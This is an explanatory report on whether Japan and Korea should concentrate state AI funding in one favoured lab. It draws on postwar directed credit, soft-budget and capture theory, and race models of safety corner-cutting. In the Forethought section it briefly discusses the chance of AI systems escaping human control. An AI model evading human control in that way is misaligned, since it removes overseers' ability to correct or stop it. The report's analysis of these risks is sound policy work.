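# National AI champions: what Japan's and Korea's experience with state-financed firms predicts for a single favoured AI lab

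## What national champions are and how states finance them

A national champion is a domestic firm that its government helps to become large and internationally competitive. In the decades after the Second World War, Japan and South Korea turned steelmakers, shipyards, computer manufacturers and chip makers into national champions with cheap credit, equity and government orders. Both states are now paying for domestic AI models, and they must again choose whether to spread the money over several developers or give most of it to one.

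Japan's industry ministry picked a single company, Noetra, a new firm led by SoftBank. TechNews' *打造國產 AI 日本政府將金援軟銀「AI 專案」* (2026) put the support for the first fiscal year at about 390 billion yen. Korea has been running an elimination tournament among several teams. *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reported that the country now plans a separate contest for 4.7 trillion won (US$3.5 billion) of state investment in a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time.

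Officials argue for concentration on grounds of scale. Ryu Je-myung, Korea's second vice science minister, had asked companies and experts whether giving each tournament team a few more chips would close the gap. They agreed that it would not, Ryu told reporters in Seoul on 2 October, as 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to drop the weaker national models once a frontier-level one exists, and doubts the point of funding both. By contrast, the lawmaker Park Jeong-ha warned at a parliamentary audit that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could amount to a monopoly privilege, as 서 (2026) reported in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.

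In this report, state-directed finance means loans, grants, guarantees and equity for which the government, rather than private lenders, chooses the recipients. A favoured lab is an AI developer that receives most of its government's finance, computing power or orders for AI models. If four teams receive equal grants, each has state backing but none is a favoured lab. Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing most of its business. External oversight is inspection, testing and enforcement by bodies that the firm does not control. This excludes a lab's own safety team, however good, and any outside evaluator the lab can dismiss at will.

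### How directed credit worked

The main tool in both countries was directed credit, which is bank lending that the state steers to chosen firms or industries, usually below the market interest rate. The government first holds interest rates below the level at which the supply of savings would match the demand for loans. Firms then want to borrow more than banks can lend, so whoever allocates the loans decides which firms can build factories. The state can also set a performance condition, a target such as an export volume that a firm must meet to keep its support, and give firms that miss it lower priority for loans.

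In Japan, much of the money came from households. Families put their savings into post office accounts, and the Ministry of Finance pooled those deposits with public pension reserves. From 1953 it distributed the pool through the Fiscal Investment and Loan Program, a yearly plan that ran alongside the ordinary budget. The ministry's policy history places the programme among the fiscal measures that followed the peace treaty. One recipient was the Japan Development Bank, a state bank founded in 1951, which made long-term loans to industries such as electricity, shipping, coal and steel. Private banks often took such a loan as a sign that the government backed the borrower, and lent to it too.

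The Bank of Japan influenced private banks more directly. Under a practice known as window guidance, it told each large bank how much it could expand its lending in the coming quarter. These banks relied on central-bank credit, so they had reason to comply. Werner traces the design to the German Reichsbank of the 1920s, whose methods Japanese officials copied, and to German economists who saw banks as channels for official guidance.

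The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set the priorities. It drew up plans with industry councils, allocated scarce foreign currency, approved licences for foreign technology and gave firms "administrative guidance", which had no legal force but which few ignored. Its retiring officials often took jobs at firms or bodies the ministry had supervised, a practice called *amakudari*. The ministry that succeeded MITI picked Noetra.

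Calomiris and Himmelberg examined policy loans to Japanese machine tool makers from 1963 to 1991. They stress that government set priorities between industries, and lending agencies then chose among firms without political interference. They add that in countries unable to keep those two decisions separate, directed credit may create more problems than it solves.

Korea's government controlled lending more directly, because it owned the banks. The military government that took power in 1961 under Park Chung-hee seized the large private shareholdings in the commercial banks, and the following year it put the central bank under the finance ministry. Officials could then order banks to make "policy loans" at special low rates for purposes such as exporting or buying machinery. Kim and Cho find in *Credit policies and the industrialization of Korea* that the government directed more than half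 of all bank credit.

Domestic savings were too small for the state's plans, so it also brought in money from abroad. A Korean firm that wanted to import a cement plant or a blast furnace applied for approval to borrow overseas. If officials agreed, a state-controlled bank guaranteed repayment. The guarantee protected the foreign lender if the firm failed, so the lender charged a lower rate than the firm could have obtained alone. According to K-Developedia, a Korean archive of development history, the Korea Development Bank was the main channel for such funds into priority sectors, and the same controls left lasting distortions.

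The system reached its height in the heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979, which promoted steel, non-ferrous metals, machinery, shipbuilding, electronics and petrochemicals. The government created the National Investment Fund to pay for the drive. By law, banks, insurers and public funds had to put part of their new deposits or reserves into the fund, which lent the money at low interest rates for projects in the chosen industries. Much of the credit went to the chaebol, large family-controlled business groups with firms in many industries.

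Kim and Cho argue that close consultation with industry, close monitoring and, above all, exports kept queues of this kind from filling with the friends of ministers. A ministry can misjudge a firm's promise, but it can see whether foreign customers buy the firm's ships. Kim and Cho also describe a competitive business environment, whereas Gotoh (2025), in *Patient capital, corporate governance and investment in digital innovation*, argues that from 1962 to 1987 ties between state and chaebol ranked highest in the Korean system and competition between firms ranked low. Both accounts can be true if Korean firms competed hard for foreign customers while being sheltered from competition at home. That possibility means export success alone does not prove that champions lacked market power.

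The sources closest to the institutions tend to praise them most. *Policy based finance*, by Kato, Shibata and colleagues, calls Japan's system one of the most successful of its kind, but this is weak evidence because the Japan Development Bank helped to produce the study. Kato, Shibata and colleagues also concede that the worldwide record is mixed, which is more useful because it means that the Japanese and Korean cases come from the favourable end of that record.

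### The subsidy inside one loan

A cheap loan contains a gift, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Suppose a shipbuilder borrows 10 billion won for five years, pays interest annually and repays the full sum at the end. The market rate is 15 percent and the policy rate is 8 percent. (These figures are invented.) The firm saves 7 percent of 10 billion won, or 700 million won, every year. Because money saved in year five is worth less than money saved now, the yearly savings have to be discounted at the market rate. With *L* for the loan, *m* for the market rate, *p* for the policy rate and *T* for the number of years, the subsidy is

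*S* = *L* × (*m* − *p*) × [1 − (1 + *m*)^−*T*] / *m*

With the numbers above, the subsidy is worth 10 billion × 0.07 × 3.352, or about 2.35 billion won. The state has in effect given the shipbuilder nearly a quarter of the loan. If prices rise by 12 percent a year, the real interest rate is 1.08/1.12 − 1, or about minus 3.6 percent, so the firm pays back less purchasing power than it received.

Nobody votes on this subsidy. It comes at the expense of savers, who earn low interest on their deposits, and of the smaller businesses that the bank turns away. Under the formula, the subsidy grows in proportion to the loan, so the firm that borrows most gains most. The formula understates the benefit to a firm in a new industry, because no private bank would have lent to it at 15 percent or any other rate.

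### Control and losses under different instruments

Governments now use a wider mix of financing instruments. *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI* (Buzna, 2026) describes AI as the successor to last century's steel and semiconductor policies, and lists public investment, loans, tax incentives and risk-sharing in a Korean support package of US$22.6 billion. These instruments differ in how much influence they give the state and how much it could lose.

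Suppose the state supplies a firm with 100 billion won and a private bank lends it another 100 billion. The firm fails with assets worth 60 billion. If the state made a loan that ranks equally with the bank's, each lender recovers 30 billion. If the state bought shares, the bank takes all 60 billion, because creditors are paid before shareholders. If the state gave a guarantee instead, a second private bank would lend the firm the other 100 billion and the state would promise to cover any loss on that loan.

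| Instrument | What control the state gets | State's loss if the firm fails | State's return if the firm thrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Contract terms, and the power to stop later instalments | 100 billion | None |
| Loan | Loan conditions, and the power to refuse renewal | 70 billion | Principal and interest |
| Guarantee | Approval before the loan, little afterwards | 70 billion, due at default | A fee at most |
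| Equity | Votes, information and perhaps board seats | 100 billion | A share of the firm's value |
| Procurement | Specifications, and the power to change supplier | Any advance payments | The goods or services |

The loss column describes what happens if the government lets the firm fail. If the firm has good reason to expect the state to cover its losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint, the differences in the table shrink. For example, a loan that a ministry always renews is in practice equivalent to shares without voting rights.

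Korea's frontier project moves from grants to equity. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon said at the October audit that the tournament gives each firm about 1,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, while the new project would supply 10,000 or more. 서 reported that the ministry chose an open call and an equity investment because handing those GPUs to the tournament's winners would have invited charges of favouritism. The open call addresses that charge, but the equity investment does not obviously do so, since it gives the government a financial interest in the winner's success that a grant would not. 안 reported that any investment must also pass a financial review at the Korea Development Bank, which returns a central institution of the old system to its former role.

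A computer scientist at Keimyung University told 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, that the government should become the first customer of domestic AI firms, so that start-ups can build the delivery record that other buyers ask for. Public procurement can sustain many suppliers in this way, but it can also entrench one if the state buys everything from a lab it partly owns.

### Measuring concentration

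Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, or of a programme's resources. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares:

- Four equal firms: 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500
- Shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent: 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400
- One firm: 100² = 10,000

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the 70 percent firm accounts for nine-tenths of the second total. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For a support programme, the index is 3,333 when three teams share the resources equally, 5,000 when two do and 10,000 when one team receives them all.

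A market can have a high HHI even if no firm in it has much market power. A country's only steelmaker has an HHI of 10,000 among domestic producers, but it cannot charge much above the world price if customers can import steel freely. A state-backed lab is similarly constrained if its users can quickly switch to an American or Chinese model. Conversely, four equal firms that agree on prices may have a great deal of market power at an HHI of 2,500, and MITI at times encouraged cartels. Assessing market power therefore also requires checking whether rivals can enter, whether buyers can leave, and whether the state has closed off imports or reserved its own orders for the champion.

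### Two predictions and the evidence for them

Critics of national champions make two claims that the Japanese and Korean record can test. The first is that a firm that receives most of its government's support will gain more market power at home than its costs and quality explain, and will keep that power after the support was due to end. Cases in which new rivals displaced the favoured firm, or in which the state withdrew its support because of poor results, would count against this claim.

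The other prediction is that a government which has staked money and prestige on a firm will inspect it less, disclose less about it and punish it more lightly than a comparable firm without such backing. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it supervises rather than the public. If a regulator shut down a champion's plant at real cost to the government, that would be evidence against this prediction. Either prediction could hold without the other, since regulators may still be very lenient with a firm that struggles against foreign competitors.

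Economic theory can specify the conditions under which each result should follow, but not how large it will be. Statistical studies compare industries that received directed credit with industries that did not. They are most informative about output, exports and concentration, and seldom measure safety. Histories of single firms show the order of events, such as whether protection came before or after dominance, but historians tend to write about famous firms. The richest material on oversight comes from official accident inquiries, whose investigators could question inspectors and read internal files. These inquiries exist only where something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often promoted industries fail. Comparisons of regulators before and after reform have to fill part of that gap. For the AI programmes themselves, there are contracts, budgets and selection rules to study,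 but almost no outcomes yet.

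## Theory: market power, discipline and safety when the state favours one firm

### Support in return for performance

Many governments subsidised new industries after 1945, but many of the subsidised firms never became competitive. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden attributed Korea's better record to what its government demanded in return. Firms that received cheap loans and protection from imports had to meet performance conditions, mostly export targets. Those that met them could expect licences to enter other profitable industries. Those that didn't could lose their credit, and the government, which owned the banks, sometimes transferred a failed firm's factories to another business group. Amsden called this exchange reciprocity.

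Reciprocity works only if the state can observe performance and is willing to cut off a firm that fails. Safety is much harder to observe than exports, because a lab that has had no accident may have been careful or lucky. The state's willingness to cut a firm off also tends to weaken over time. If a business group earns a new licence with each success, it eventually employs so many people and owes the banks so much that a minister will hesitate to let it fail.

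Reciprocity also does little to limit market power. If the state keeps imports out, a firm can meet its export target by selling abroad at a loss and recover the money by overcharging customers at home.

### Why a state keeps paying for a bad project

The soft budget constraint is the reverse of Amsden's reciprocity. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term to explain why managers of socialist enterprises, who expected the state to rescue them from losses, paid little attention to profit. Most economists attributed these rescues to political motives, such as the fear of unemployment.

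*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that even a funder with no political motives may rescue bad projects. In the model, a bank cannot tell good projects from bad ones when it makes the first loan. A good project pays off after one period. A bad one pays nothing unless the bank lends again, and even then it never earns enough to cover both loans.

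In an invented example, a poor project needs two loans of 100 each and is worth 130 to the bank once finished. The bank would have done better to refuse the first loan, since the project costs 200 in all. But once the first 100 is spent, the bank makes the second loan, because it loses 70 by finishing the project and 100 by stopping. Managers of poor projects foresee this, so they apply for money in the first place.

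If the funds are instead split between two banks, the second loan has to come from a bank that did not make the first. The first bank must promise the second bank part of the proceeds, so it gains less from supervising the project and supervises it less. The second bank cannot see how much supervision took place, but it can infer that there was less. If the finished project is now worth only 90, nobody will lend 100 to complete it, and managers of poor projects do not seek funding.

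Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the contrast grows if the single funder aims at social benefit rather than profit, as a ministry is supposed to. They also doubt that legal penalties would help, because a threat to jail managers is not very credible when they are needed to finish the project. The same applies to a lab where only a few senior researchers can repair the model that failed its tests. Termination also deters only people who would lose by it, so founders who expect to leave a cancelled project with valuable skills and better job offers will start it anyway.

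Divided funding stops bad projects that drag on, but it also stops slow projects that would be very profitable. In an extended version of the model, small banks finance only quick, modest projects, while big banks accept some bad projects to finance the lucrative slow ones. Everyone can be better off with the big banks. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might describe the patient bank finance of Germany and Japan. Frontier AI models need large sums and may take years to pay off, so the argument for a single patient funder applies to them too.

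A company with both public and private shareholders could recover some of the lost discipline if the private investors were free to refuse later funding rounds. But this works only if the state does not then cover the shortfall.

### How a second lab makes the threat credible

Dewatripont and Maskin's model splits funding among several funders. A government can get a similar effect by splitting its support among several labs, because it can then move its money from one lab to another.

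Suppose a favoured lab fails a safety audit halfway through a project. Finishing the project costs another 40 and yields 60, so stopping it loses the state 20, regardless of what has already been spent. If the state has also funded a second lab that can deliver a model worth 58 for the same 40, switching to that lab still gains the state 18, so it loses only 2 by stopping the first project.

The state may still want to carry out its threat, because doing so will make future labs take audits more seriously. The threat is credible only if that deterrence is worth more than 20 when there is one lab, or more than 2 when there are two. If deterrence is worth 10, a state with one lab lets it finish, while a state with two labs switches and gains 8, minus the cost of keeping the second lab going.

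Write *V* for the value of the champion's finished model, *W* for the value of the second lab's, and *c* for the cost of finishing either. If *V* is greater than *c*, and at least as great as *W*, the cost of carrying out the threat is

(*V* − *c*) − max(0, *W* − *c*)

If the second lab's model is worth 45, the cost is 15. If it is worth 40 or less, the cost is 20 and the second lab adds no discipline. A weak second lab therefore adds little discipline. Korea's plan to give one frontier project at least ten times as many GPUs as each tournament team received would probably widen the gap between *V* and *W*, even if the tournament teams survive.

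The example makes some generous assumptions. Both labs might fail the same audit, particularly if they copy each other's methods, and the state would then have no alternative. The example also assumes that the failed model is still worth 60. If the audit reveals a defect that would cause harm worth 25, finishing the model is worth only 35 and costs 40, so a state that counts the harm will stop even without a rival lab. The second lab matters most when the harm would fall on people the ministry does not count, or would come after the minister has left office.

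### Capture, and what would prove it

The discussion so far applies when the state knows that the audit failed. Theories of capture deal with how the state can fail to learn this, or why nobody commissions the audit.

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit and that, apart from subsidies, they most want control over entry. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth a fortune to a few firms but cost each customer too little to be worth a protest, so only the firms organise. A single champion can lobby even more easily because it does not need to reach agreement with other firms first. A firm that starts with a cheap loan can therefore go on to gain protection from competitors.

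*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models a legislature that relies on an agency to find out a firm's true costs. The agency sometimes finds proof that the firm could produce more cheaply, which the firm wants it to hide. The legislature can reward the agency for reporting the proof, or write contracts that leave the firm less to gain if the agency hides it.

Their model concerns costs, but the reasoning extends to safety tests. Suppose four labs share state support worth 400 equally, and a lab that failed a test would lose its whole share. Each lab would give up to 100 to hide a failure. Favours such as a future job are an inefficient way to pay, so suppose a third of the value is lost and the inspector receives at most 67. A single lab with all the support would give up to 400, and the inspector could receive 267. The state has to make honest reporting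 worth more than that to the inspector, whether through pay, career prospects or the risk of punishment. *Amakudari* is one way for a lab to reward an inspector without handing over cash.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), complained that scholars diagnose capture far too easily. Leniency alone does not prove that an industry has captured its regulator. In their account, an investigator must first say what the public interest required, in a form that others could dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The investigator must also show that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

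State-backed champions often fail the last part of this test because a government that owns shares in a lab may go easy on it without any lobbying, since it shares in the profits and the embarrassment. By Carpenter and Moss's standard that is not capture, but the public is no safer. The distinction matters for reading official accident inquiries, because limits on lobbying would not stop a ministry from protecting its own investment.

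### Spreading support across competitors

If concentrated support weakens discipline, spreading it across firms should improve performance. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai et al., 2015) presents a theory of why it might and tests it on Chinese manufacturers.

In the model, two strong firms prefer to work in different industries to avoid competing. In an example with invented figures but the model's structure, each strong firm can produce at a cost of 8 per unit, smaller firms produce at 9, and customers in each industry spend 360. A strong firm alone in its industry charges 9, sells 40 units and earns 40 without improving anything. If it cuts its cost to 6, it earns 120, so the improvement is worth 80. If both strong firms are in the same industry, the price falls to 8. A firm that keeps its cost at 8 then earns nothing, while one that cuts its cost to 6 sells 45 units and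 earns 90, so the same improvement is worth 90.

In the model, a tax break for every firm in one industry can draw both firms into it, while a tax break for a single firm leaves the structure of the industry unchanged.

The test used records of all medium and large Chinese manufacturers from 1998 to 2007. For each city, industry and year, Aghion and colleagues used each firm's share of the subsidies to calculate an HHI of support, which runs from 0 to 1. They measured performance by total factor productivity, the output that a firm's labour, capital and materials do not account for. When explaining a firm's performance, they left its own subsidy out of the index, since officials may give more money to firms that are already doing well. They also compared each firm with itself over time.

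In the first estimate, moving from fully concentrated to fully dispersed subsidies was associated with about 3.9 percent higher productivity. The figure was 8.6 to 10.3 percent for tax holidays and 5.7 to 8.5 percent for cheap loans. The estimate for subsidies roughly tripled when the index gave more weight to young firms, but did not rise when it gave more weight to large firms.

These results are evidence against concentration but are weaker on some other points. The paper recommends directing subsidies to industries that are already competitive, yet its main estimate of the effect of doing so is indistinguishable from zero. Aghion and colleagues had no direct data on state-directed lending, so they inferred it from the interest firms paid. Firms that paid below-average interest had productivity 1.0 to 1.6 percent lower than other firms, perhaps because banks steered cheap credit to weak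 borrowers. Cities that spread their subsidies widely may also be better run in ways the data do not record.

Scale is the larger difficulty for Korea and Japan. China's market has room for many efficient producers in most industries, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller economy may not. They suggest that competition abroad can replace competition at home, as when Korea made supported firms export. Dispersed support has caused problems even in China. In *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) describe a range of competitive high-tech industries there, but also destructive competition among local governments.

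Aghion and colleagues also argue, in a point that connects their work to Stigler's, that firms have less reason to lobby for aid they expect to share with close competitors, because they expect to profit less from it. They did not test this, and their study measures productivity, not safety. Competition may well push firms to cut costs by taking fewer precautions.

### The case for a lab without rivals

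People who worry about AI accidents often see competition as the main danger. A lab that expects a competitor to release first has a reason to shorten its tests, while a lab without competitors can take its time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a short mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers another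 team's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, it has added ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives

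*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*

Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or more enmity between them. They take more precautions when μ is larger, because ability then counts for more relative to corner-cutting. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero.

The other two cases have similar formulas. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, they give these probabilities of disaster:

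| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, information about teams' ability increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that it is always safest for teams to know no one's ability, including their own, although with low enmity and a small μ, knowing everyone's ability can be safer than knowing only their own. By this reasoning, a tournament that publishes its teams' scores would encourage them to take fewer precautions. The model gives no reason against publishing how careful each team has been, because its teams learn only about ability.

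Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If teams know only their own ability and μ is 10, the probability of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

This is a good argument that racing is dangerous, but a much weaker one that a champion would be safe. The lone team is perfectly safe because the model assumes that its managers suffer fully from a disaster, know how to prevent one, and lose nothing by taking precautions except their place in the race. The first assumption fails for a lab with a soft budget constraint, because the state pays for part of its failure. The second probably fails for every lab. The model also has no regulator, no customers and no engineers at a rival firm who might notice a false safety claim, so it does not show what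 a government loses when the rivals disappear.

### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, covers many of these missing considerations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The note considers a merger of all Western efforts, which would be far larger than a Korean or Japanese champion, but several of its arguments do not depend on size.

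A single project would end racing between Western companies. It could also pool their chips, and a longer lead over China might give it time to pause at a dangerous moment. Thieves would have fewer systems to attack, and the project could draw on government security.

Forethought doubts how much of this would happen. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. China might respond to a merger by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause.

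The main objection to a single project is the power it would have. Fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, as the theory of market power predicts, and it would be closer to the government. Rules could limit these effects, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But Forethought argues that such rules would be weaker than competition, because a government can reverse a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

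Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. The answer depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI systems are to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of a catastrophe of that kind below 10 percent. Someone who puts it at 50 percent could accept every argument in Forethought's note and still prefer one project, if they also believed the project would use its freedom from rivals to go slowly. Forethought also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

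It answers the argument from scale with arithmetic. If revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Rising costs therefore point to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. This reply is weaker for a middle-sized country whose labs may earn far less than they spend.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a US-led partnership of governments and companies that would jointly fund the largest training runs. Japan and South Korea are among the proposed members. Belfield expects training costs to reach tens of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford, and compares the partnership to the programme that built the F-35 fighter.

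Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. A purely national project comes first on security but last on resistance to misuse, on avoiding harmful races and on keeping the peace. The rankings are one author's judgements, but Belfield gives specific reasons for them. Several governments would have to justify a common project to their own publics, allies who disliked a decision could withdraw, and no single leader could easily take a reckless step in secret.

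The right to withdraw makes the allies somewhat like Dewatripont and Maskin's separate banks, since a failing project would need more money from several treasuries. However, Belfield expects Washington to make most decisions and consult the others, which would weaken the effect. The F-35 is also a discouraging precedent. Several countries were paying for it, yet Belfield concedes that it is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

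If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers would give it first access to their most advanced chips and perhaps, eventually, temporary exclusive access. Companies could join or settle for smaller models. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to one, and says it would require strong scrutiny by legislatures and courts. Licensed companies in each member country would then adapt the common model and sell access to it. A national champion could survive as its country's licence holder, with much less to build and possibly just as much market power at home.

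### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

The race model does not distinguish between domestic and foreign teams, but the difference matters to a government. A government with two capable labs at home can punish one and still get a domestic AI model from the other. A foreign lab would be a poor replacement, because the government started the programme to avoid depending on foreigners. Choosing a single champion removes the domestic alternative without reducing the number of foreign competitors.

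Favouring one firm may also make foreign competition more hostile. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if the United States treats advanced AI purely as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will read every tie between an American lab and its government as evidence of containment. Both governments then have a reason to pull their labs closer. A lab that is funded by a state and serves its ambitions can look like a threat to national security rather than just a commercial competitor.

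The race model gives a rough idea of how these effects might offset each other. Suppose eight teams are racing, four of them in one country, with μ = 2 and enmity of 0.6. If no team knows anyone's ability, the probability of disaster is 1 − 2/(0.6 × 8), or 58 percent. If the country then merges its four teams into one champion, five teams remain. The risk falls to 33 percent if enmity stays at 0.6. If the merger alarms the other teams and enmity rises to 1, the risk is 60 percent, slightly higher than before the merger.

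Foreign rivalry also provides an argument against inspection. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri's main reply is that leads do not last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed soon loses its advantage. This reply is persuasive about leads, but the paper is less persuasive about the costs of regulation. It argues that good rules often help innovation, but much of the research behind that claim concerns environmental regulation. A minister may find the argument for speed useful whether or not it is sound, particularly when the country has only one lab to inspect.

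Some evidence suggests that a government can be strict with a strategically important lab. The Cairo Review describes how US officials temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had judged ready for release. Washington was working closely with several American labs at the time. The episode is consistent with the argument that a government can be stricter with one lab when it has others to turn to, although a single case cannot show that having alternatives made officials more willing to act.

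Foreign models can still hold down a champion's prices, but only while domestic hospitals, banks and ministries are free to buy those models. A government that reserves these orders for the champion on security grounds loses this check on prices and becomes more dependent on the lab it is supposed to inspect.

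## Statistical studies of directed credit, growth and concentration

Most of the good statistical evidence on national champions comes from Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973 to 1979. The drive is useful to study because its timing depended more on politics than on the state of the economy. In 1969 President Nixon told Asian allies to take primary responsibility for their own defence, and by early 1971 a third of the American soldiers in Korea had left. Park Chung-hee's government then wanted the steel, machinery and electronics that an arms industry needs. Park's assassination in October 1979 stopped the drive, and the next government soon withdrew most of the tax breaks and special loan rates. Economists can therefore follow firms and industries before, during and after the support, and compare them with others that received little or none.

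### Output and prices in the promoted industries

Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, used official surveys to follow 278 narrowly defined manufacturing industries from 1970 to 1986. The laws behind the drive named about 100 of them. Lane used difference-in-differences, which compares growth in those industries with growth in the rest. For example, if output tripled in the promoted industries and rose by half in the others, the estimated effect of the drive would be a doubling of output.

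After 1973, the promoted industries had on average 128 percent more output than this comparison would predict, 17 percent more value added per worker, and prices nearly 10 percent lower. They were also about 11 percentage points more likely to gain a comparative advantage, which Lane defines as Korea having a larger share of world exports of a product than of world exports overall. The gap in output persisted through the 1980s.

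These results would be misleading if officials had picked industries that were about to take off anyway. Lane offers several pieces of evidence against this. The two groups grew at similar rates before 1973. Foreign lenders expected Korean heavy industry to fail, and in 1969 the World Bank helped to block a steel mill because it saw no comparative advantage there. Korea was also more likely to gain an advantage in these products after 1972 than other countries at a similar level of development. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Lane used 88 broader industries, with data from 1967 onward, the estimate for output was about 77 percent.

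The study cannot isolate the effect of directed credit, because the promoted industries also received tax breaks and cheaper imported inputs. Lane acknowledges that it also leaves out the cost of the drive.

Lower prices are weak evidence against market power. Suppose that, after allowing for inflation, experience cuts a shipyard's cost per tonne from 100 to 70, and the yard lowers its price from 105 to 90. Customers pay less, but the yard's margin rises from 5 to 20. A second yard with the same costs might have pushed the price down to 75. Lane's data show that prices in the promoted industries rose less than other prices during the inflation of the 1970s, but they don't show how much lower those prices would have been with more competition.

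How the champions' customers fared is a better test of whether the champions overcharged. Lane found that Korean industries that relied on promoted firms' products did better than others, which suggests that those firms did not badly overcharge them. Among industries outside the drive, each additional percentage point of inputs from promoted industries was associated with about 4.4 percent more output after 1973. Industries that relied more on these inputs also saw their own prices fall relative to those of other industries, although that trend may have begun before the drive.

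### Firms that received foreign loans

Korean firms that got official approval to borrow abroad had to report the terms. For *The Long-Term Effects of Industrial Policy*, Choi and Levchenko (2021) collected these reports from the national archives and matched them to company accounts. From 1973 to 1979 the government approved 369 foreign loans to manufacturers. The loans totalled 17 percent of Korea's 1972 gross domestic product (GDP), but only about 9 percent of the firms in the data received any. The average interest rate was 9 percent a year in dollars, or about 1 percent after American inflation. Many other firms borrowed on an illegal domestic market at 30 to 40 percent.

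Officials may have chosen firms with unusually good or bad prospects, so comparing borrowers with other firms would not show what the loans achieved. To address this, Choi and Levchenko used the location of the drive, which the government concentrated in nine southeastern areas, possibly because they were far from the North Korean border. Within those areas, firms in the promoted industries received much more credit than other firms, while elsewhere the difference was small. They used only the part of a firm's credit predicted by this combination of industry and place, a technique called instrumental variables.

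Choi and Levchenko found that doubling a firm's credit raised its total sales growth between the early 1980s and the late 2000s by 8.3 percentage points, or about 0.3 points a year. The estimate for the whole period is uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 15 points. The effect is modest but surprisingly durable, given that firms repaid the loans in six years on average. The firms also became more productive. Once the analysis allows for other influences, industry and place predict credit only moderately well, and by a common rule of thumb the link is borderline too weak to use. Choi and Levchenko could still rule out a zero effect using tests designed for weak links.

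Choi and Levchenko also used markups to look for market power. A markup is the ratio of a firm's price to its cost of producing one more unit, so a firm that exploits customers should have a high one. The loans had no detectable effect on how markups changed after 1981, which Choi and Levchenko take as a sign that sales grew because the firms got better. But the accounts needed to estimate markups begin only in 1982, so a firm that gained a high markup in 1978 and kept it would show no change. The result is evidence that market power did not keep growing, but it is little evidence of whether firms kept any power they had gained during the drive.

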